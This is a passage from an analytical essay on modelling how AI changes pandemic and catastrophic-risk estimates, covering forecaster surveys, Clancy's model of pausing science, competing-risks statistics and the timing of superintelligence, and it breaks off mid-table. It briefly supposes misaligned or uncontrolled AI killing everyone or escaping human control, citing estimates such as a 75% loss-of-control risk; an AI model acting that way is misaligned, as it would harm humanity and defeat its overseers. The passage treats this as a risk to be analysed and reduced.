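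*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general version of this approach, in which a panel of experts estimates how each quantity in a risk model changes with AI's abilities. Such a model still relies on guesses, but it shows where they are. A critic of Righetti's model can replace R and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with a single figure of 1.5%.

### How well did forecasters predict the laboratory trial?

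Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial provided a rare chance to check forecasters' beliefs against a result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a 2026 follow-up to the earlier forecasting work. Before the trial's results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

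| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts in between. The groups were small, so chance may explain some of the gap. The virologists' main mistake was to think that far too many novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

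The forecasters also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they knew the trial's result. Three months later, after seeing the result and one another's forecasts, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

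Righetti, who helped run the trial, cautions in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what AI can do because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose the problem.

The first of the two surveys is also a rough check on the 2025 study. It took place after August 2025, when o3's score on the virology test was already public. If forecasters had reacted to that score as the 2025 experts had predicted, the median should have been about 1.5%, but it was 0.3% again. The comparison is imperfect because the panels were different and AI companies had strengthened some safeguards in the meantime. The newer survey also explicitly counted laboratory accidents and outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything,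 have raised its figure. According to TIME, the institute planned to question the original experts again, which would be a better check. Until then, the 0.3% is a good reason to doubt that a high test score by itself makes an epidemic five times as likely.

### Why did a fivefold uplift only double the risk?

The same forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

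The most natural explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. Skilled scientists, states and laboratory accidents can also cause outbreaks, and help for novices leaves those routes as they were. If novices account for a share s of the risk and their part becomes five times as large, the total is multiplied by

1 + (5 − 1) × s

A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% requires s to be one-third. Another survey question supports this value. When the forecasters supposed that half of the novices succeeded, ten times the 5% baseline, their median forecast was 1.3%. With s at one-third, a tenfold increase for novices would quadruple the total from 0.3% to 1.2%.

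Righetti's model gives nearly the same result. Before AI improves, people without a biology PhD account for about a quarter of the attacks in the table. If they became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the total risk would double.

Even if laboratory skill is only one of many obstacles, the probabilities of the steps along a single route multiply, so a fivefold rise in laboratory success should make a novice five times as likely to complete the whole route. The increase would be smaller only if something else changed as well, for example if the extra people who succeed in the laboratory were worse at planning. Forecasters may also have doubted that success in a supervised trial carries over to a real attack. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters saw a weaker link between the trial and outbreaks than between the trial and the ability to make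 a virus.

The forecasters didn't expect such a large uplift soon. Their median predictions for the AI group were 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

Several surveys from 2026 ask about AI and catastrophe more broadly. In May and June, the institute asked its panel of AI experts about an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe of that size:

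| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters estimate that rapid AI progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods but by more than 12 up to 2030, so the multiplier depends on the period even within a single survey.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that chance to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some participants argued that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the remaining dangers as largely separate from AI. These shares depend partly on how each person would classify an AI-assisted pandemic, as well as on how likely they think one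 is.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The median of four leading models gives a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, compared with 2% from the human experts. If AI's abilities advance faster than the models expect over the next six months, reaching the 75th percentile of their forecasts, their risk estimate for 2030 is 1.42 times as high. These numbers deserve some weight because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, but nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that human experts disagree so much that even the baseline for judging the models is uncertain.

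A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher figures. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for 2025 to 2030. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026) gives the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities as 12%. That is about 2.5% a year, or eight times the usual 0.3% for an epidemic. The 12% isn't a forecast of pandemics, because the category isn't limited to biology and a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

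### When can an analyst multiply by five?

Multiplying an older estimate of pandemic risk by five to allow for AI can go wrong in several ways, the most basic of which is confusing evidence with cause. The experts in the 2025 study estimated the risk if AI did well on a test by early 2026. A high score that early would be a sign that AI is advancing quickly in general, but the score itself wouldn't cause epidemics.

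Suppose AI progress is fast in 20% of possible futures, where the annual risk is 1%, and slow in the other 80%, where it is 0.2%. The average risk is 0.36%. Suppose also that AI passes the test by 2026 in 90% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones. Of the futures where it passes, 69% are fast, and the average risk is 0.75%. Learning that AI passed the test therefore roughly doubles the forecast, although passing does no harm in itself and training a model to fail wouldn't halve the risk.

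The forecasts about safeguards have a similar problem. If every major economy required DNA screening, governments would probably also be taking biosecurity more seriously in other ways. Some of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may reflect those differences, so funding only screening and protection against jailbreaks might reduce the risk by less than the forecast suggests.

Medians can also mislead by hiding disagreement. In the 2026 follow-up, a quarter of the forecasters initially put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The ratio of two medians also may not match any forecaster's view of how much AI multiplies the risk. For example, three experts might put the baseline risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, and the risk after some advance in AI at 1.5%, 0.3% and 2% respectively. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%,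 but the experts' own multipliers are 15, 1 and 2.

A multiplier for epidemics that kill 100,000 people may also be wrong for much larger ones. The threshold in the 2022 tournament was 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, and the multiplier for extinction may differ again. A chatbot that helps novices make a known virus might greatly increase the risk of a moderate epidemic but barely change the risk of extinction. AI that helps skilled scientists design new pathogens could instead raise the risk of extinction more. In Righetti's model, adding help with discovering new viruses raises the annual risk only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because the epidemics are deadlier, so multiplying the original deaths by the change in probability would miss most of the increase.

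Finally, the older estimate may already include some of AI's effect. This matters little for the 2025 study, because few participants expected AI to pass the test by early 2026. It matters much more for a forecast that runs to 2100. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought AI was 80% likely to gain some dangerous ability early in the century, and that the annual risk would be 1.5% with it and 0.3% without it. The forecaster's overall estimate would have been

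0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.26%

When the ability arrives, the estimate should rise from 1.26% to 1.5%, an increase of about a fifth. An analyst who instead multiplied 1.26% by five would get 6.3%, more than four times what the estimate should be.

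## What happens to the study's answer when AI is put back in?

Adding AI's effects back into Clancy's equations one at a time shows how the answer changes. Apart from the results credited to him, the figures below are illustrations calculated this way, not forecasts. Most use the simpler of his two versions, which has an exact solution. With the biorisk experts' forecasts, the return on science in that version is 239 times the return on giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A negative return means that pausing science for a year would do more good than harm.

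### What if AI makes engineered pandemics more likely?

The obvious change is to raise d, the extra yearly risk of death from new biological capabilities. Experts in the survey described in the previous section expected AI to make epidemics about five times as likely, so one could try multiplying d by five. The ranges in the table cover both versions of the model.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
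|---|---|---|
| d in Clancy's study | 0.0385% | 0.0021% |
| Increase needed to reach break-even | 3.4 to 4 times | 63 to 74 times |
| d after a fivefold rise | 0.19% | 0.011% |
| Return on science after a fivefold rise (simpler model) | −70 | 305 |

A fivefold rise reverses the answer for anyone who trusts the experts and barely affects it for anyone who trusts the superforecasters.

The factor of five is only hypothetical, because it comes from a question about much smaller epidemics and the forecasts behind d already include some help from AI.

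It's unclear whether d is the right number to multiply. That number covers only the increase in risk when the time of perils begins, whereas a chatbot that helps a novice make a known virus raises the risk that already exists. If AI multiplied only that existing risk by five, the world would be more dangerous, but d would stay at 0.0385%. The case for science would hardly change, because pausing science can't delay the misuse of a virus whose genetic sequence is already public.

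### What if the dangerous knowledge is already published?

Clancy considers a stronger form of this possibility, which he calls being "too late". As he described it to 80,000 Hours, the scientific literature may already contain everything needed to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind will keep improving AI whatever happens to science policy, and eventually a model will be able to organise that knowledge and guide someone through it. Pausing science would then sacrifice income and health without delaying the danger.

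His results for a danger that starts at once are:

| d | Return if a pause delays the danger | Return if it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 325 | 330 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 227 | 305 |
| 0.132% | 0 | 251 |

The return in the right-hand column falls as the danger grows, because fewer people live to enjoy what science produces. But it stays positive unless d reaches 100%.

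At a d of 0.132%, science is worth nothing on balance if a pause would delay the danger, and 251 if it wouldn't. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect a return of

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 251 ≈ 125

AI can therefore make the world more dangerous and science more worth funding at the same time. Suppose AI makes published biology usable and so more than triples the experts' d, from 0.0385% to 0.132%. If a pause could have delayed the danger before but no longer can, the return on science rises from 227 to 251. An analyst who accounted for AI only by raising d would wrongly conclude that the return falls.

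The same reasoning makes the result less negative in the fivefold case. With a d of 0.19%, the return is −70 if a pause delays the danger and about 222 if the pause comes too late, so science is worth funding if the chance of being too late is above 24%. Clancy, who stresses that he isn't a biologist, puts that chance at about 50%.

His estimate covers very different pathogens, though. The recipe for a known virus is plausibly already available, but this is less plausible for a pathogen that could kill everyone. Michael Dickens, whose essay on AI and extinction came up earlier, thinks nobody yet knows how to make one. So even if it is too late to delay ordinary bioterrorism, it may still be possible to delay the creation of a pathogen that could cause extinction.

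The "too late" case also assumes that AI doesn't depend on the science being paused. Clancy himself gives a reason to doubt this. Demand for video games led companies to develop chips that process data in parallel, and people separately put vast amounts of text online. Together these made large language models possible, though neither seemed to have much to do with AI risk. If university research contributes to AI in similarly unexpected ways, a pause would delay the danger after all, along with any protection AI might bring.

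### What if AI transforms the world sooner?

Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the present epistemic regime will end, mostly because of transformative AI. At that rate, the regime has a 67% chance of lasting another 20 years. If the yearly chance were 10%, the regime's chance of lasting that long would be 12%.

This matters because in the model the dangers begin after 15 years and the benefits only after 74. Raising the yearly chance from 2% to 5% removes about 69% of the weight on welfare between years 15 and 74, but almost 99% of the value of the benefits, because they start later and have less time to build up.

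| Yearly chance of leaving the regime | Chance it lasts 20 years | Break-even d | Return, experts' d | Return, superforecasters' d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Clancy) | 67% | 0.1545% | 239 | 326 |
| 3% | 54% | 0.064% | 21 | 53 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.014% | −7 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.0004% | −2 | −0.1 |

With the experts' d, the recommendation reverses when the yearly chance of leaving the regime reaches about 3.6%. If Clancy's figures for the other ways of leaving it stay the same, that corresponds to a 48% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. With the superforecasters' d, the recommendation reverses at about 7.7% a year, which corresponds to a 78% chance over the same period. The transformation doesn't have to be harmful to have this effect.

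These assumptions are not extreme. The highest estimate from the panel that Clancy used, a roughly 45% chance of AGI by 2043, implies a total yearly chance of about 3.3%, just below the level at which the answer reverses. He told 80,000 Hours that 2% seems too high by historical standards, and that he chose it because he expects the future to be stranger than the past. He also anticipated that others would ask, "why not pick 5%?" At 5%, anyone who accepts the experts' d should prefer the pause.

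Some people in the industry expect much faster change. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark put the chance of AI systems being capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. If such systems ended the regime as soon as they arrived, the yearly chance of it ending would be nearly 30%. But they might not, and Clancy gives explosive economic growth only a 10% to 20% chance because trials, regulation and scarce materials would still slow everything down.

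At a yearly chance of 10%, the negative returns are tiny compared with the original 239, so the decision to pause science hardly matters within the present regime. The model also leaves out the benefits that discoveries would continue to bring after that regime ends, and the years that pandemic victims would have lived. Nobody knows which omission is larger. We can conclude that Clancy's positive result depends on AI not arriving too soon, but not that a pause would be right if it did.

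### Would AI make science more valuable?

The last calculation changed the horizon but kept the benefits of science the same. AI could also increase those benefits or deliver them earlier. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, cites the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded for work on protein design and structure prediction, as one of several recent awards involving both AI and science. If AI tools make each discovery more useful, Clancy's estimates are too low because they rely on past trends.

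Earlier delivery would help most if AI is about to transform the world, but most of the delay is hard for AI to remove. A finished technology takes 54 of the 74 years to spread around the world. If AI eliminated the other 20 years, and the yearly chance of leaving the regime were 5%, the chance that the regime lasts until the benefits arrive would rise only from about 2% to 6%.

Clancy doubts that more intelligence would remove the rest. He told 80,000 Hours that some countries use technology 50 years behind that of the United States and could catch up without inventing anything. Yet even the most successful have grown by only about 10% a year, because incentives, institutions and many small obstacles slow them down. The makers of a weapon would face fewer of these obstacles, so faster development could also make the danger arrive sooner.

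AI may also replace some academic research. Clark describes how a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008, and the system had a complete proof on the third day.

Suppose AI would soon make four-fifths of the discoveries that universities now make, both beneficial and dangerous. A year's pause in university science would then lose only a fifth of the benefits and delay the danger by about a fifth of a year. The return with the experts' d would fall from 239 to about 48 but stay positive.

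The sign could change if AI replaced some kinds of research more than others. If AI companies made the dangerous discoveries and universities still ran the clinical trials, university science would look better, much as in the "too late" case. It would look worse if AI took over most of the useful work and left universities with experiments on live pathogens. Clancy left out AI's own dangers on the grounds that academic grants don't drive AI progress, but that reason would no longer hold for a funder who responded by paying for AI research systems.

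### How much does the extinction result change?

With the experts' forecasts and the more realistic model of health, Clancy finds a pause preferable if the future is worth more than 95 years of present global welfare. If AI makes the yearly extinction risk five times what the experts forecast and everything else stays fixed, that threshold falls to about 20 years. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the same change lowers the threshold from about 19,000 years to 3,800.

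Holding everything else fixed favors science, because the risk of extinction is also part of d. Multiplying that risk by five raises the experts' d from 0.0385% to about 0.130%, just below this model's break-even of 0.1315%. Science then has almost no net benefit to offset the loss of the future, and the threshold falls to less than one year.

Two other adjustments raise the threshold. In Clancy's extinction formula, the time of perils starts immediately. If it starts in 15 years instead, there is a 26% chance that the regime will have ended first, and the threshold rises from 20 years to about 27. An even chance that it is too late to delay the means of extinction would at least double the threshold. But many people expect civilisation to have far more than 50 good years ahead of it, so these adjustments wouldn't change their answer. With the experts' forecasts, anyone who values the long-run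 future highly had a reason to prefer the pause even without AI in the calculation. Including AI strengthens that reason, unless it is almost certainly too late to delay the means of extinction.

### Can science race to safety?

In the analysis so far, only a new regime such as transformative AI ends the time of perils. Ordinary science might end it too, for example by producing a drug that works against almost any virus, or ultraviolet lighting that disinfects indoor air. If so, faster science could shorten the dangerous period. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument about economic growth, which Clancy adapts under the heading "Racing to Safety".

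In his example on 80,000 Hours, dangers begin in 10 years and a cure arrives in 30. If science goes twice as fast, the dangers begin in five years and the cure arrives in 15, so people spend 10 years at risk instead of 20.

Clancy cites evidence that research follows need. The US National Institutes of Health tend to spend more on diseases that kill more Americans, although no official policy requires it. Funding usually changes slowly, but the institute responsible for infectious diseases received large increases during the AIDS epidemic in the 1980s and again in the 2000s, when people feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were about covid-19, and researchers started more clinical trials than a threat of that size would normally prompt.

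That shows scientists can change direction quickly, but not that they can find a solution quickly. Clancy points out that AIDS took a long time to bring under control, and that the rapid covid-19 vaccines relied on decades of earlier research. The forecasts give the racing argument some further support. The experts' answers imply that, if the present regime lasts, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% in the following half-century. But Clancy doesn't know whether the experts expected better technology or better preparation. If protection depends mainly on stockpiling masks and building monitoring systems, a later start would be safer. He gives the racing argument about a 50% chance of being right.

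It is also weaker for the decision in Clancy's study, which concerns a single year of science. In his example, gaining one year would make the dangers begin after nine years and end after 29. People would still spend 20 years at risk, with one dangerous year added at the beginning and one removed 20 years later. With a 2% yearly chance of leaving the regime, the later year counts for 67% as much as the earlier one, so removing it offsets most of the added risk. With a 10% chance, it counts for only 12%, because AI will probably have ended the regime before the cure arrives. The sooner people expect transformative AI, the less they gain by trying to speed up a cure that universities would find later.

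AI may also erode the advantage that defenders have now. In an appendix, Clancy supposes that large organisations such as governments can use new technologies T years before small groups can. If the stock of technologies grows at a rate g, large organisations have (1 + g)ᵀ times as many. Now suppose AI gives small groups a fraction x of the technologies they lack. The advantage shrinks to

1 / [x + (1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ]

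With a 20-year lead and 5% growth, large organisations have 2.7 times as many technologies as small groups, and doubling the growth rate raises this ratio to 6.7. If AI gives small groups half of the technologies they lack, doubling growth raises the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.7. Faster science still favours defence in this model, but by much less than it does without AI.

### Which findings survive?

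AI could change several of these assumptions at once. The next table uses the experts' d and combines a greater danger with an earlier transformation. Science is still worth funding if the chance of being too late is higher than the figure in the last column, which leaves out any extra value placed on avoiding extinction.

| Change due to AI | Return if a pause delays the danger | Return if it is too late | Chance of being too late needed |
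|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 305 | 0% |
| d five times as high | −70 | 222 | 24% |
| 5% yearly chance of leaving the regime | −7 | 4 | 64% |
| Both | −50 | 3 | 94% |

Someone who agrees with Clancy that the odds of being too late are even would still fund science in the second row, but not in the third or fourth. With the superforecasters' d, the return stays positive even when both changes apply, but only barely, at about 1.

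Clancy's finding that science does more good than harm therefore holds even with a large increase in danger if the superforecasters are right, but it depends on AI if the experts are right. The size of the benefit he estimates depends on AI in either case, because with the superforecasters' d, a 5% yearly chance of leaving the regime removes about 99% of the return. The extinction result still depends mainly on which forecasts people believe and how much they value the future.

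Discussions of AI and biology are mostly about how much AI helps attackers. This decision depends at least as much on how soon AI will transform the world and whether the dangerous knowledge is already published. An analyst who ignored those two factors could recommend the wrong policy even with a perfect measure of AI's help to attackers.

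## If AI may soon transform the world, how much do the other risks still matter?

A pandemic forecast for the rest of the century assumes that the world will stay recognisable for that long. Transformative AI could break that assumption by killing everyone, by protecting people so well that pandemics stop being a serious danger, or by changing laboratories, medicine and governments so much that today's yearly risk is no guide to later risk. In each case, today's risk lasts only until the transformation, so a lot depends on whether a pandemic happens first.

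### The chance that a pandemic comes first

Suppose a severe pandemic has a constant hazard rate h, transformative AI has a constant hazard rate a, and neither affects the other. The chance that neither has happened by year t is e^(−(h + a)t). The chance that the pandemic then strikes first, within a short time dt, is h·e^(−(h + a)t)·dt. Adding this up over all future times gives

P(pandemic first) = ∫₀^∞ h·e^(−(h + a)t) dt = h / (h + a)

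If h is 0.1% a year and a is 5%, the chance is 0.1/5.1, or 2.0%. Without AI, the same h gives 9.5% over a century. The first figure is lower because the average wait for AI is 20 years, so people are exposed for much less than a century.

Suppose that weaker AI triples h to 0.3% before the transformation. The chance that a pandemic comes first rises to 0.3/5.3, or 5.7%. An analyst who leaves AI out reports 9.5% for a century, which is too high by a factor of 1.7. Allowing for the shorter period but keeping the old yearly rate gives 2.0%, which is too low by a factor of nearly three. Tripling the rate but keeping the full century gives 26%, which is even further off. Modelling only one of AI's two effects can therefore give a less accurate estimate than leaving AI out.

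These figures stop at the transformation. If h stays at 0.1% until then, the chance of a severe pandemic over the whole century depends on what comes afterwards:

| Yearly pandemic risk after the transformation | Chance of a severe pandemic within a century |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 0.1%, as before | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 34% |

The first row covers both a world that AI has made safe and one where AI has killed everyone. Preventing an earlier pandemic is worth far more in the safe world, because the people it saves have a future.

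Futures without transformative AI also count for more than their probability suggests, because other risks have longer to play out in them. Imagine a 20% chance that transformative AI won't arrive this century, and otherwise a 5% chance each year that it will. If the pandemic risk is 0.1% a year until AI arrives and ends the danger, the total risk over the century is about 3.5%. More than half of that comes from the 20% of futures in which AI doesn't arrive this century.

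### Competing risks

In medical statistics, a *competing risk* is an event that prevents another event or changes its chance of happening. For example, a patient who stops taking a drug because it doesn't work can no longer stop because of side effects. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* (2026) explains that the standard method treats such patients as if they were still at risk, and so exaggerates the chance of the event it is measuring. In *Lessons learned*, a 2024 analysis of hospital patients, the estimated chance of dying within 30 days was 37% when discharge was ignored and 24% when it was counted as a competing event.

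It is much harder to work out how large one risk would be if the other didn't exist. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that researchers can't do this using only data on which event came first and when, unless they assume something about how the risks are related. Whatever pattern of deaths they observe, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same pattern, so the good fit of a model with independent risks is no evidence that the risks are independent.

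In Tsiatis's example, animals can die of two diseases. The chance that an animal would escape the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

H(t₁, t₂) = e^(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

The last term links the diseases. If only the first disease existed, the chance of surviving to age 10 would be e⁻¹, or 37%. A researcher who had perfect data on deaths but assumed the diseases were independent would calculate e⁻², or 14%.

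The same problem arises with AI. Imagine 100 possible histories of the next 50 years. A pandemic comes first in 10, transformative AI comes first in 60, and neither happens in the other 30. If AI had never arrived, the number with a pandemic could be anywhere from 10, if none of the 60 AI histories would have had one, to 70, if all of them would have. Assuming independence and constant hazard rates gives 16, but these counts are no evidence for that number over others in the range.

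Even from a perfect forecast of the actual world, we could not infer the risk in a world without AI. Clancy had to assume something like independence between AI's arrival and dangerous biology to turn tournament forecasts into risks "if the regime lasts". That assumption is doubtful because cheap computing and fast science would bring both forward.

*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (2024) calls the independence assumption untestable and prefers to estimate how often an event happens with the competing risks still present. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, add that imagining a world without the competing events is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. They also point out that a treatment can make one event more common just by making its competitor rarer. Delaying AI would have the same effect on pandemics. If *a*, the annual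 chance of transformative AI, fell from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of a pandemic coming first would rise from 2.0% to 3.8%, even though the annual chance of a pandemic had not changed.

### Would it be safer to delay AI?

That increase has to be weighed against any gain in AI safety from a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the two for *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than the best humans in practically every field. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between *state risks*, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as people remain vulnerable, and *step risks*, which come from taking a particular step, such as creating the first superintelligence.

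McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. Each year of delay also adds about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, based on Toby Ord's estimates. By these figures, waiting a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

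Other dangerous technologies weaken the case for delaying AI. Ord's estimates of existential risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it might protect people from all of these, whereas a delay could mean facing them first and AI afterwards. McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe. Slowing the other technologies would be a better way to make sure superintelligence comes first.

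Yet even 8% a century is only about 0.08% a year if it is spread evenly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises an earlier model by Binder that gives the break-even point. If p is the chance that superintelligence goes well, waiting is worthwhile as long as

(yearly increase in p) / p > yearly background risk

On McAleese's numbers, p rises from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%. Hurrying would be safer only if the background risk exceeded about 2% a year, 25 times the figure above. Tripling that figure to allow for AI's help to attackers still wouldn't make hurrying safer.

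But the one-point gain is a guess. If a year of research adds only a tenth of a point, the break-even falls to 0.2%. Waiting is then better at a background risk of 0.08%, but going ahead is better if that risk triples to 0.24%. In that case, someone deciding whether to delay AI couldn't leave out its effect on biology.

A delay can also make AI more dangerous. McAleese warns that if computer hardware keeps getting cheaper during the delay, more groups will be able to afford a superintelligence, including some without a safety team.

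*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a much shorter delay. An AI company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path. Because computing power quadruples every year in the model, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to that path, and can use much of the rest for safety. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a research group, one such policy leaves an 8% risk of losing control of AI, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

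Gan leaves out pandemics and other background dangers, and here the omission is harmless. A year's delay would add 0.08 percentage points of background risk, or 0.24 if AI tripled it, which is tiny compared with a fall in AI risk from 75% to 8%. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, that ten-year delay would add roughly 0.8 to 2.4 points. That matters to someone who puts AI risk at a few per cent, but much less to someone who puts it at 75%.

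### Whose deaths count as background risk?

Unlike the previous calculations, Bostrom's includes the background risk that people already alive will die of ordinary causes, as about 170,000 do every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

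An average of 40 years of remaining life corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, which values distant years as highly as near ones, this rate reverses the answer from McAleese's numbers. A 2% proportional gain in safety is worth waiting for if the risk during the wait is extinction at 0.08% a year, but not if it is death at 2.5% a year.

The longer versions allow for discounting, risk aversion and faster safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom thinks background dangers could rise during that pause, because AI systems just short of general intelligence might spread bioweapons or provoke a war. This favours a shorter pause, though doubling the death rate changes his results only modestly.

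*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people alive today. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom says he set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk, and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Häggström (2026), in *full speed ahead*, nonetheless interprets the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. For someone who gives future generations much weight, ordinary deaths can't justify a large risk of extinction, and the relevant background rate is again much closer to 0.08% than to 2.5%.

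Another argument for speed does not depend on ordinary deaths. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a version of the racing argument that Clancy considered, in which faster progress shortens the time a society spends at dangerous levels of technology. Speed doesn't help if the danger comes from the steps of progress themselves, such as dangerous experiments, because each one is equally risky whenever someone does it.

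Speed also helps only if protective measures keep up. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is the product of a technology term, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and a protection term, which shrinks as (1 + t)⁻² whatever happens to technology. When k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of long-run survival is e⁻², or 14%. If faster progress raises k to 1.5 and protection doesn't speed up, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. But AI could easily speed up virus design more than the installation of air filters, in which case protection would fall behind.

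### Could superintelligence protect people from everything else?

People who argue for hurrying assume that a successful superintelligence would end the other risks. Dickens, who argues that AI will first make biology more dangerous, replies that a superintelligence could end those risks only by controlling the world. As long as people keep learning more biology and are free to use it, some of them could make a weapon. Preventing this completely would require leaving all science to AI, or giving a government so much control over society that few people would call the result a success.

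Dickens sees another trade-off in the length of time between AI that accelerates biology and AI that can stop every attack. A shorter gap means less biological risk. At 0.3% a year, the risk is 0.6% over two years and 5.8% over 20. But a two-year gap leaves very little time to make sure that the superintelligence is safe, so the futures with the least biological risk may have the most risk from AI.

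The reply is strong against people who expect AI to eliminate biological risk, but weaker against those who hope AI will reduce it. Better vaccines and cleaner indoor air would protect people without anyone having to control what biologists do. If they cut a yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, the risk over a century would fall from 9.5% to 1%. That would satisfy most governments, but not someone hoping humanity will last for millions of years, because at 0.01% a year a catastrophe would still come after 10,000 years on average.

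The research organisation Rethink Priorities examined that more ambitious hope. It identified 18 premises behind the story that aligned AI brings lasting safety and that reducing existential risk is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. They cover the danger today, what AI could solve, whether the future would be good, and how much a vast future should count morally. One is that the other risks don't destroy humanity before aligned AI arrives. Rethink Priorities gave no probabilities for the individual premises but thought it reasonable to have low confidence in the story as a whole.

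Counting premises can make almost any story look unlikely. If all 18 were necessary and independent, the story would have a 1.8% chance if each premise was 80% likely, and a 40% chance if each was 95% likely. Rethink Priorities says that the premises aren't a strict logical argument and that some may be unnecessary. The claim that AI would greatly reduce pandemic risk depends on far fewer of them, since it doesn't involve space settlement or the moral value of a large population. Still, the list includes possibilities that a simple model leaves out, such as a world that AI makes richer but no safer, or one where even aligned AI speeds up dangerous biotechnology.

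### Do short timelines make other work pointless?

Some people who expect transformative AI soon conclude that charities and governments should stop working on most other problems. They argue that aligned AI will solve those problems, that misaligned AI will make them irrelevant, or that the world will change too much for present plans to work.

Opponents of this view answer that benefits in the years before the transformation still count. Even a cure that AI designs quickly would take time to reach people. And if the future is too unpredictable to justify work on pandemics, it may also be too unpredictable to justify much of the work on AI.

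A more moderate version of the argument survives these replies. AI could make other work less valuable without making it useless, and how much less depends on when the benefits come. Suppose a project's benefits end when AI transforms the world, which has a 5% chance of happening each year. Compared with the same project in a world without AI, its value would be:

| Project | With a possible transformation | If AI also triples the danger until then |
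|---|---|---|
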